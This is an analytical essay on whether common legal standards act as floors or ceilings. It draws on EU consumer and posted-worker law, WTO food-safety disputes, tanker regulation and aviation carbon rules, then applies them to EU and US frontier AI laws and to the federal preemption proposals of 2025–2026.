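Until the early 2000s, most EU consumer law set minimums. Buyers had at least seven days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman, for example, and some countries gave them longer. The Commission argued that these differences discouraged companies from selling abroad and shoppers from buying abroad. In 2002 it proposed moving to maximum harmonisation, which prevents countries from setting stricter rules than the EU's. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive followed in 2005, with a general ban on misleading and aggressive selling and a list of 31 practices that are always unfair.

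Belgian law banned most offers that tied one product to another. The oil company Total offered drivers with its loyalty card three weeks of free breakdown cover whenever they bought at least 25 litres of fuel, and VTB-VAB, which sold breakdown cover, sued under that law. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep such a general ban, because tied offers were not on the directive's list. Belgian courts could still stop an individual offer that was unfair.

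The best argument for a single rule is that a minimum gives sellers little certainty. A shop that meets the EU minimum may still break the law in any country with stricter rules, so it has to check each one. Suppose a legal check costs €5,000 per country. A small online shop that expects sales of €20,000 in a country, at a margin of 10 percent, would earn €2,000 there before paying for the check, and so lose €3,000 by entering. The cost would matter little to a large retailer. Uniform rules may therefore help small companies most and give shoppers more choice.

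Opponents reply that countries have different problems and should be free to try different solutions. If nobody may try a stricter rule, legislators also lose a source of evidence about what works, as Buzbee argued of federal ceilings in the United States. A uniform text also doesn't guarantee uniform law, since national courts still decide what counts as unfair.

A maximum can be stricter than the minimum it replaces. In 2011 the EU set a uniform 14-day period for cancelling doorstep and online purchases, which gave buyers more time in countries that had allowed seven days. Strict countries have more reason to insist on a high common level when they can't keep their own rules. But the Commission had wanted to make many more rules uniform, including remedies for faulty goods, and governments refused. British buyers would have lost their right to return faulty goods at once for a refund. In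 2019 the EU let countries extend the 14 days to 30 for purchases during uninvited home visits. This suggests a reasonable dividing line between online and doorstep sales, because the cost argument is strong for online sales, which cross borders, and weak for doorstep sales, where the seller has to know only one country's law.

### Laval and the posted workers

Belgium lost its ban because governments had openly agreed on a maximum. In the case of Laval, a Latvian building company, the Court of Justice read a directive as setting a maximum, although its wording pointed to a minimum.

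The European Union's *Directive 96/71/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) concerns posted workers, whom an employer sends to another EU country for a limited time. Its preamble refers to "a nucleus of mandatory rules for minimum protection". The host country must apply its own terms to these workers on a list of matters that includes working time, paid holidays, minimum pay and safety. Under the preamble, these rules must not prevent terms more favourable to workers.

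According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 18 December 2007* (2007), Laval posted about 35 workers to Sweden in 2004, partly to build school premises in Vaxholm. Sweden had no statutory minimum wage, and unions and employers negotiated builders' pay site by site. The builders' union wanted Laval to sign the Swedish collective agreement and pay 145 kronor (about €16) an hour, based on the wages of skilled builders around Stockholm. Laval said it would pay 13,600 kronor a month (roughly 80 an hour for a 40-hour week), plus meals, accommodation and travel. Signing the agreement would also have required Laval to pay 8.2 percent of its wage bill towards insurance, industry funds and the union's pay reviews.

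In November 2004 the union blockaded the site, and the electricians' union joined in December. The Latvian workers went home at Christmas and did not return. Laval sued, and the Swedish labour court asked the Court of Justice whether the blockade was compatible with EU law.

The Court began with pay, holding that the directive covered only minimum rates, and only if a country had set them by law or through certain kinds of collective agreement. The union's 145 kronor was not a minimum, and Sweden had not used any of those methods. Sweden therefore could not rely on the directive to make a foreign company negotiate its wages site by site.

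The Court then considered the parts of the Swedish agreement that were more generous than Swedish law, such as those on holidays. The unions could point to the directive's clause protecting more favourable terms, but the Court held that this clause did not let the host country make foreign companies meet terms that "go beyond the mandatory rules for minimum protection", because the directive would then lose its effect. On this reading, the clause protects a worker whose terms are better at home and an employer who chooses to offer more.

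The Court accepted that collective action is a fundamental right and that protecting workers can justify restricting trade in services. But it found no such justification for the blockade, because Laval already had to respect the minimum rules. The pay demands did not justify it either, because foreign companies could not find out in advance what they would owe. Laval had asked the responsible Swedish authority whether there was a minimum wage, and the authority replied that wages were for unions and employers to settle.

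So the minimum became a cap only on what Sweden and its unions could force on foreign companies. Swedish builders could still face a blockade if they refused to sign a collective agreement. The labour court later ordered the unions to pay Laval 550,000 kronor in damages.

In 2008 the Court applied the same reasoning to the German state of Lower Saxony, which required companies working on public contracts to pay the locally agreed wage. A Polish subcontractor had paid its workers less than half that wage. The Court ruled that the state could not demand the agreed wage because the wage agreement did not bind the whole building industry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Rueffert judgement summary* concluded that the posting directive was now a "maximum Directive".

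The Court could have decided otherwise. Carter (2018), in *Equal Pay for Equal Work in the Same Place*, notes that its own legal advisers, the advocates general, had disagreed with it in both cases. In the German case, the adviser thought the clause on more favourable terms allowed a host country to protect workers better, provided it treated local and foreign companies alike. Carter criticises the rulings, but the directive's history suggests to him that its main purpose was to settle which country's law applies to posted workers, and that it was probably not a minimum standard of the usual kind. If so, Laval is weaker evidence of how courts will treat ordinary minimums than critics suppose.

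Carter also reports the Commission's estimates that posted construction workers earned 10 to 15 percent less than local ones in Denmark and 25 to 35 percent less in the Netherlands, even when their employers obeyed the directive. The rulings can't explain the whole gap, because the directive required only minimum pay even before them. The ceiling also depended on how the host country wrote its own rules. In 2015 the Court allowed Finland to treat a whole skill-graded wage scale as minimum pay, because the scale was in an agreement that bound every employer in the trade.

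### What changed in 2018

*Directive (EU) 2018/957 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration", which covers every element of pay that the host country makes compulsory by law or by qualifying collective agreements. After 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives reasons, posted workers get all of the host country's compulsory employment terms except those on supplementary pensions and on making and ending contracts. An employer can't restart this period by replacing one posted worker with another. The directive also states that it does not affect the right to strike.

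The sentence on more favourable terms, which the Court had interpreted narrowly, is almost unchanged. A host country can now demand more because the list of compulsory terms is longer, but it may still be unable to demand anything beyond that list. Carter thinks the new definition of pay would cover the wage that the Swedish union wanted. He is less sure that a local authority could require a wage above the one that applies to private contracts, as Lower Saxony did.

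Ten national parliaments, most of them in eastern Europe, objected that the revision would take away their companies' competitive advantage. Hungary and Poland then challenged it, and the Court of Justice dismissed both cases in 2020. The dispute is hard to classify because a higher wage protects Swedish builders and any Latvian builder who gets the job, but it may also mean that the Latvian company doesn't win the contract.

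### Hormones in beef

International standards have a similar double role in world trade law. Under the WTO agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government may set a stricter rule, but must base it on a risk assessment, a scientific evaluation of the harm the food could do. If the evidence is insufficient, it may set a provisional rule while it looks for more.

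The main test came from Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which it applied to imports from 1989. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996, soon after Codex had approved five of the six hormones in dispute by a narrow vote. The first panel treated any departure from Codex as an exception that Europe had to justify. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that approach. It held that choosing a higher level of protection is a right in itself, that the complaining country must first present evidence of a breach, and that countries must base their rules on international standards but need not copy them.

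Europe lost anyway, because its studies examined the cancer risk of the hormones in general, not the risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view. One expert had estimated that eating such meat might cause breast cancer in at most one woman in a million. But he had not studied the residues himself, and the judges did not consider his estimate enough to support the ban.

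Europe kept the ban, which is still in force. From 1999 the United States imposed punitive duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a further 11.3 million Canadian dollars. Together, these goods were worth about 30 cents a year for each person in the EU. The EU commissioned new studies and banned one of the hormones permanently, and in 2009 it settled with the United States by offering a larger quota for hormone-free beef. The Codex standard made it more expensive for the EU to be stricter, but the EU could bear the expense. A small country that depends on a few exports might have given in.

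In *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, Fontanelli (2011) argues from these presumptions that international standards serve as a ceiling. He says trade judges treat a standard as a measure of how much trade restriction is necessary. He points to the WTO's other agreement on product rules, which covers matters such as labelling. It requires governments to use international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Its examples of good reasons for departing from them, such as climate and geography, leave little room for a country that simply wants more protection.

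The American chemical rules in Perlman's data seldom follow the pattern that Fontanelli's account would predict, since some tightened towards Codex standards and others loosened towards them. The two findings are compatible because Fontanelli describes what happens if a dispute reaches the judges. Few disputes do, because another government must think a complaint is worth the trouble. The United States can also defend a strict rule more easily than most countries can. Thailand, for example, softened its law on marketing infant formula without any ruling.

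Kalderimis (2004), in *Problems of WTO Harmonization and the Virtues of Shields over Swords*, objects to trade agreements that regulate health rules only to stop them from interfering with trade. He proposes applying such agreements only after a complainant has proved a breach of the basic trade treaty, the GATT. That might have helped Europe, because its ban covered European beef as well as imports, and the Appellate Body had rejected the panel's finding that the ban was disguised protection.

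The threat of a WTO ruling is weaker in 2026 than it was in 1998. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the case by appealing, unless it has joined the alternative appeal system that the EU and some other members use.

### Foreign ships and United States v. Locke

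The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea itself limits how strictly a country can regulate foreign ships off its coast. It lets ships pass peacefully through any country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal country may make rules against pollution there, but on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of foreign ships it may only apply generally accepted international standards. The convention also requires each country to hold ships flying its own flag to at least those standards. The same IMO rule on tanker hulls can therefore be a minimum for the country where a ship is registered and a maximum for the country whose coast it passes.

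The reason is that nobody can rebuild a ship between one country's waters and the next. Countries have much more freedom to regulate ships that enter their ports. After the *Prestige* sank while passing Spain, Spain and France ordered single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil out of their 200-mile zones, and shipping countries disputed their right to do so. Several European governments then asked the IMO to ban such ships from a large area of the Atlantic. They dropped the proposal after other members objected, and in 2004 the IMO agreed instead to require ships carrying heavy oil to report before entering the area.

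The same conflict arose inside the United States. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Washington State wrote tanker rules that went beyond federal and international ones. The tanker owners' association, Intertanko, sued. The state won almost entirely in the lower courts. Governments of other shipping nations complained to the US government, which joined the case on Intertanko's side.

In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Washington State on four of its tanker rules, which covered crew training, English-language skills, staffing of the watch and accident reporting. Following a 1978 case, also about Washington, the Court distinguished between two kinds of rules. Congress had left the design, crewing and operation of tankers entirely to federal regulators, so states could add no rules of their own in those areas, even if tankers could obey both sets. But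 states kept some power over local hazards, such as a narrow or crowded channel, where federal regulators had not acted. The justices sent the remaining rules back to the lower courts. Washington later offered tanker companies its standards as a voluntary programme.

This is ceiling preemption, although federal law contained no clear statement that states could not go further. The justices inferred the ceiling from the subject, because ships move between jurisdictions and the federal government has regulated them since its earliest years. Tankers still had to meet the federal rules, but Washington lost the extra protection, and other states lost the chance to see whether its rules worked.

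### Aviation and the EU's carbon scheme

The EU narrowed its carbon rules for airlines without having lost in court. From 2012, the rules required every airline to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on flights to or from European airports, including the part of the flight outside Europe. American airlines challenged the scheme, but the Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011.

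Other governments then applied pressure. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Airbus said China was holding up orders for its aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights to and from other continents, so that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, could agree on a global measure.

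In 2016 ICAO adopted CORSIA, which requires airlines to offset part of their emissions with carbon credits. Airlines must offset emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level on the routes it covers. If those emissions were 100 units in 2019 and are 110 now, airlines must offset 25. Under the EU scheme they would need allowances for all 110, and an allowance has usually cost several times as much as a credit.

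In its resolutions, ICAO presents CORSIA as the single global measure, to keep countries from creating a patchwork of their own. EU governments formally reserved their right to differ, but the EU still extended its exemption for long-haul flights several times, citing the global scheme each time, and charged only for flights within Europe. The EU had originally retreated because of threatened retaliation, four years before CORSIA existed. The weaker global measure then gave it a reason not to return to its first plan.

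The last extension, in 2023, runs to the end of 2026. The law required the Commission to report by July 2026 on whether CORSIA was adequate. The tests for adequacy include whether ICAO strengthened the scheme by the end of 2025 and whether participating countries account for at least 70 percent of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA falls short, the Commission is supposed to propose charging for all flights that leave Europe from 2027, including those to other continents. ICAO's assembly reaffirmed the scheme in autumn 2025 without tightening it. EU governments and Parliament would still have to approve any proposal, and they would face the same threats as in 2012.

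### The clauses that decide the outcome

Four kinds of clause largely determine whether a country can exceed a common standard in practice.

A savings clause keeps the law that contains it from overriding other laws, but its exact scope matters more than its presence. In Locke, Washington relied on a clause in the federal oil pollution law that preserved the states' power to impose additional requirements concerning oil discharges. The justices noted that the clause was in the part of the law on liability and compensation, and refused to extend it to the part on how tankers operate. The constitution of the International Labour Organization has a broader clause, which preserves any law, award, custom or agreement that gives workers better conditions. That would have covered a collective agreement like Sweden's.

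A savings clause also has little force outside its own treaty. The tobacco control convention encourages countries to exceed its minimum, but other governments still challenged Australia's law on plain cigarette packets under WTO rules. The dispute began in 2012, and Australia won it in 2020.

A presumption of conformity protects whoever follows the common standard. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives one to companies that follow approved technical standards. The presumption doesn't make a stricter national rule unlawful, but it gives a cautious ministry a reason to adopt the common standard, which is almost certainly safe from challenge, over a stricter rule that it may have to defend.

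The cost of that defence depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a stricter food rule would bring a country benefits worth €10 million. If the country has to prove that the rule is necessary, it spends €5 million preparing the evidence and has a 30 percent chance of losing and facing €20 million in retaliation. The expected cost is €11 million, which exceeds the benefits, so the government drops the rule. If the complainant has to prove its case, the country might spend €1 million and have a 10 percent chance of losing. The expected cost falls to €3 million, and the rule goes ahead.

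Mutual recognition obliges a country to admit goods that are lawful where they were made, so the country can keep a stricter rule only for its own producers. Beenakker traces the principle in EU law to the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979. Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent alcohol, which kept out a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. The Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to admit it. Countries may still keep out foreign goods where this is necessary for reasons such as public health or consumer protection, but the court rejected Germany's arguments on both grounds.

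Holzinger and Knill predicted that a country in this position would eventually lower its own standard. Germany's beer law is a partial counterexample. In 1987 the Court ruled that Germany could not keep out foreign beers made with ingredients its purity law prohibited. Germany kept the law for its own brewers, who turned it into a selling point. But drinkers can read "brewed according to the purity law" on a label and decide whether to pay for it. They would find it much harder to judge whether a company had properly tested a product's safety before selling it.

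## Minimum or uniform rules for frontier AI in the United States and the European Union

The EU has a largely uniform law on AI, and member states may set stricter rules in only a few areas. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, only a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Three states have passed their own laws, and Congress has spent more than a year arguing over whether to override them.

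### What EU countries may add to the AI Act

Unlike a directive, the AI Act applies directly in every member state. It is largely maximum harmonisation, because it rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which leaves little room for stricter national rules. According to the Act's first recital (a non-binding introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law), the Act prevents member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorises them. Article 1, which is binding, lays down "harmonised rules" for putting AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU market.

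The Act authorises only a few additions. Countries may pass "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. They may also keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are "more favourable to workers", and allow collective agreements with such terms. This permission is more explicit than the clause the Swedish unions relied on in Laval. The Act also does not affect countries' responsibility for national security.

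If France wanted to require an outside audit of every new frontier model, the exceptions for biometrics and workers would not help. National security would be a stronger argument, because AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the dangers, but the Court of Justice does not let a government escape EU law merely by invoking security. France would also struggle to show a problem specific to its territory, as Article 114 requires, because a model available online is about as dangerous there as elsewhere in the EU. Nor could France enforce the Act's own rules on such models, since only the Commission may do that. Italy's 2025 AI law states that it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act.

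A uniform law can also bar national rules on matters that it barely regulates itself. The Act defines AI systems broadly but imposes few or no duties on most of them. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that it might prevent countries from regulating those systems. How far it does so depends on how the Court of Justice interprets the Act's scope.

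The EU's uniform standard isn't low overall. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. But the requirement for outside evaluation of these models is in the voluntary code of practice, which allows exceptions, and not in the Act itself.

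### State laws as a test

American states can regulate frontier developers without one another's consent, and so far no federal law limits what they may require. Their laws are therefore a test of whether the first state's rule becomes a minimum or a maximum for the others.

California first tried a demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and frontier developers to report serious incidents. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. California also barred its cities and counties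 from adding rules on the same subject, which is ceiling preemption on a smaller scale.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a version that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely. It dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also lacks the outside evaluation that was in the original bill. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

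This is the best evidence that the first state's law can weaken a stricter one. It isn't conclusive, because developers would have opposed the stricter text even without California's example, and President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the act. But California's law gave Hochul, who wanted a milder act, a respectable text to copy.

Illinois then went further than both with SB 315, passed in 2026, which makes outside audits compulsory. A Michigan bill would do the same but is not close to passing, while a Massachusetts bill follows California and leaves audits optional. So California's law has worked more like the focal points that Perlman found in pesticide rules than like a cap, because later states copied its structure and then made the requirements stricter or weaker.

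CSIS found four duties that recur in all these bills and in international rules: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. It also found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The result resembles a lowest common denominator, even though no state could veto another's bill. This is possibly because every legislature was dealing with the same few companies.

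Illinois may also produce a California effect, because developers release essentially the same model across the country. An audit done for Illinois covers the model that people use in Texas. Texas would benefit without passing its own law, unless developers withdrew from Illinois or made a separate version for it.

Colorado and Utah show how state rules can weaken without any federal law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination by software used in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency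 Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits probably explain only part of this, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

Utah's HB 286, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children might use. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won the Republican primary for a Senate seat with 69.5 percent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

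A letter could have this much effect partly because the same party controlled Utah's legislature and the White House. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The first serious federal attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives put into a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them, so the vote doesn't show how senators would vote on a federal safety standard that overrode state laws.

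Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also called on Congress to pass a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already does.

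In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried a similar approach, seeking comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the matter by the end of November, but the lawsuits and the loss of funds may discourage a state even if the government would eventually lose in court.

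On 20 March 2026, the White House published the outline of a national law, asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposing a new federal agency to regulate AI. States would keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. Vague words such as "undue" made it unclear which state laws would survive.

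The next proposal was the first to offer substantial safety duties in return. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The federal audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

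Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against many other state laws. Their fear was reasonable, because companies keep modifying models after release, which makes it hard to say where development ends and deployment begins.

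### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets the strictest requirements for the biggest companies. Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a risk report with each new model. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow it. For developers above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a licensed verifier would assess at least twice a year whether their precautions are good enough.

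Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as the targets.

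In the short run this would raise the legal standard in most states, which have no frontier law. It would also go beyond the laws in California and New York, which don't require audits. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The case against section 9(b) therefore rests more on who could raise the standard later than on the initial level of protection.

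Unlike the June draft, the July bill has no expiry date. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them. But the official could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If developers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the federal duties would not cover it until Congress changed the law.

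States might not be able to fill such a gap. The ban applies to obligations on anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above the threshold. A state could not, for example, make a smaller developer report the theft of its model, even though federal law would not require a report either. It is less clear whether states could require disclosure or audits from smaller developers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a court might let states regulate smaller ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw the same problem in the EU's draft AI Act, where the ban on national rules reached further than the EU-wide protections.

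The word "new" is also ambiguous. The sponsors evidently mean any duty beyond the federal ones, since they list existing state laws as targets, but a state could argue that a law already in force when the bill passes imposes nothing new.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, raises another danger, which is that companies might persuade a court that the compulsory disclosures violate their free speech rights. The ban on state laws could then survive without the federal duties, because nothing in the bill ties them together and American courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute. This is a serious concern, but Congress could remove it by adding one sentence saying that if a court strikes down either part, the other is void too.

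The bill also limits state law outside section 9. Victims of an AI disaster could not sue under federal or state law the licensed verifier that had assessed the model, unless they proved wilful misconduct. Without this protection, perhaps few organisations would take the job, but a verifier that can't be sued for negligence has less reason to be thorough.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the ban with what she called "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but allow more protective ones. As of 29 November she had not published the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that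 Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, short of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Any federal law will therefore need the support of some Republicans and probably the president. Trump has sought a national standard that removes state rules, so a federal minimum that states could exceed may not survive the negotiations.

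### One audit duty under four arrangements

Illinois's audit requirement shows what these clauses would do. In a hypothetical case, two developers have trained models above the 10^26 threshold, and Illinois requires both to have a yearly outside audit. Company A has spent $50 billion on AI over three years and has revenue far above $5 billion. Company B has spent $800 million and earns $600 million a year.

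| Arrangement | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Illinois audit | Illinois audit |
| Section 9(b) as introduced | Federal yearly audit and twice-yearly assessment | No compulsory audit |
| Floor preemption | Federal audits, plus any part of the Illinois duty that is more protective | Illinois audit |
| EU-style bar, with the EU's present rules | No compulsory audit; outside evaluation if it signs the code | The same as Company A |

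Without a federal law, Illinois can enforce its rule but may have to defend it against the Justice Department's task force. Under section 9(b), Company A would probably face closer scrutiny than before, because the federal verifier would judge whether its precautions are adequate as well as whether it follows them. Company B would be exempt because it has spent less than $1 billion, and Illinois could not require it to be audited, since auditing is one of the three closed areas.

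There would also be a gap between the state and federal duties. Suppose the new Congress passed the July text and it became law on 1 March 2027. Section 9 has no later start date, so Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audit requirement that day. Company A would have until 1 March 2028 to hire an auditor. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due in late August 2027, and if the first verifier with room for a client got its licence that December, Company A would have until December 2028 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state duties lapse only when the federal ones begin.

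Under floor preemption, Company B would still face the Illinois audit because federal law would not require a comparable one of it. Whether Company A would also face the Illinois audit depends on how the two audits are compared. If the Illinois audit checked only whether the company followed its own framework, it might add nothing to the federal one.

An EU-style bar would have the same effect on the Illinois audit as section 9(b), but it would reach much further. It would also put Colorado's rules on hiring software at risk, which section 9(b) leaves alone because they don't concern catastrophic risk. The effect would also depend on how strict the common rule was. Neither company would face a compulsory audit if Congress copied both the EU's bar and its present rules on outside evaluation, but Company A would face one if Congress combined the same bar with its own proposed duties.

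### The industry's case and the replies

Industry groups argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different laws. On a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of states that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said that such differences hurt small businesses most and could lead some to withdraw from certain states.

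These are real problems, but section 9(b) would solve few of them. Age verification belongs to the protection of minors, which the bill expressly leaves to the states. Small businesses don't train models with 10^26 operations, so state frontier laws rarely apply to them. These laws are also similar enough that a developer can mostly rely on one safety framework written to satisfy the strictest state. The remaining cost comes mainly from separate reports, deadlines and auditors, a minor nuisance for a company spending billions.

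In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption produced only half the extra revenue that CCIA assumes, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If state laws hardly affect adoption, most of the total would disappear.

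The estimate covers state AI laws in general (CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025), so it can't show what overriding three frontier laws would be worth. It also leaves out most of the harm to people that state laws might prevent, because it measures savings to the federal budget.

Supporters of preemption also point to competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said the United States should not fall behind because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The same worry about competitors delayed bank capital rules, but here the companies would face similar duties under the federal law.

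Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, accepts that a federal law could make the rules consistent, but he wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state laws and leave real contradictions to the courts. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he argues that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. For example, California rejected the audit requirement, Illinois adopted it, and the federal bill now includes a version of it.

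Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The July bill divides them similarly, although his own HB 286 covers catastrophic risks too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) likewise accepts preemption on a narrow set of frontier risks, but only alongside a strong federal regime. Its conditions in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* include mandatory standards that developers don't write alone, tests before release and a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

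The July bill meets some of these conditions. Officials would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But in less urgent cases, if a verifier found a company's precautions inadequate, the company would only have to explain how it intended to respond, unless later regulations required more. By ARI's test, the bill probably gives too little in return for a permanent ban on state rules.

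### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

A minimum standard avoids many of these objections, but it requires a way to decide which of two laws is stricter. Utah's HB 286 would have required companies to send incident reports to a state office within 15 days. The July bill would require most reports to go to the federal government within 72 hours. If the laws are compared by deadline, Utah's is weaker and the federal one would override it. If they are compared by who is informed, Utah's adds protection because a second government would learn of the incident.

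Under other American laws, different bodies decide whether a state's rules are protective enough to stand. State medical privacy laws remain in force if they are "more stringent" than the federal rules. The federal health department has defined that term, and courts apply it to one provision at a time. For financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state law gives greater protection. For car emissions, California itself determines that its standards are at least as protective overall as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency then reviews its request for a waiver.

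Who decides could matter as much as the wording of the test. If the Commerce Department decided, state frontier laws would depend on an administration that has already fought several of them. California's car standards, which rely on federal waivers, show how unstable that can be. The first Trump administration withdrew one waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress voted to revoke several in 2025. Courts are less likely to change position after an election, but they are slow, and judges in Illinois and New York might disagree with each other.

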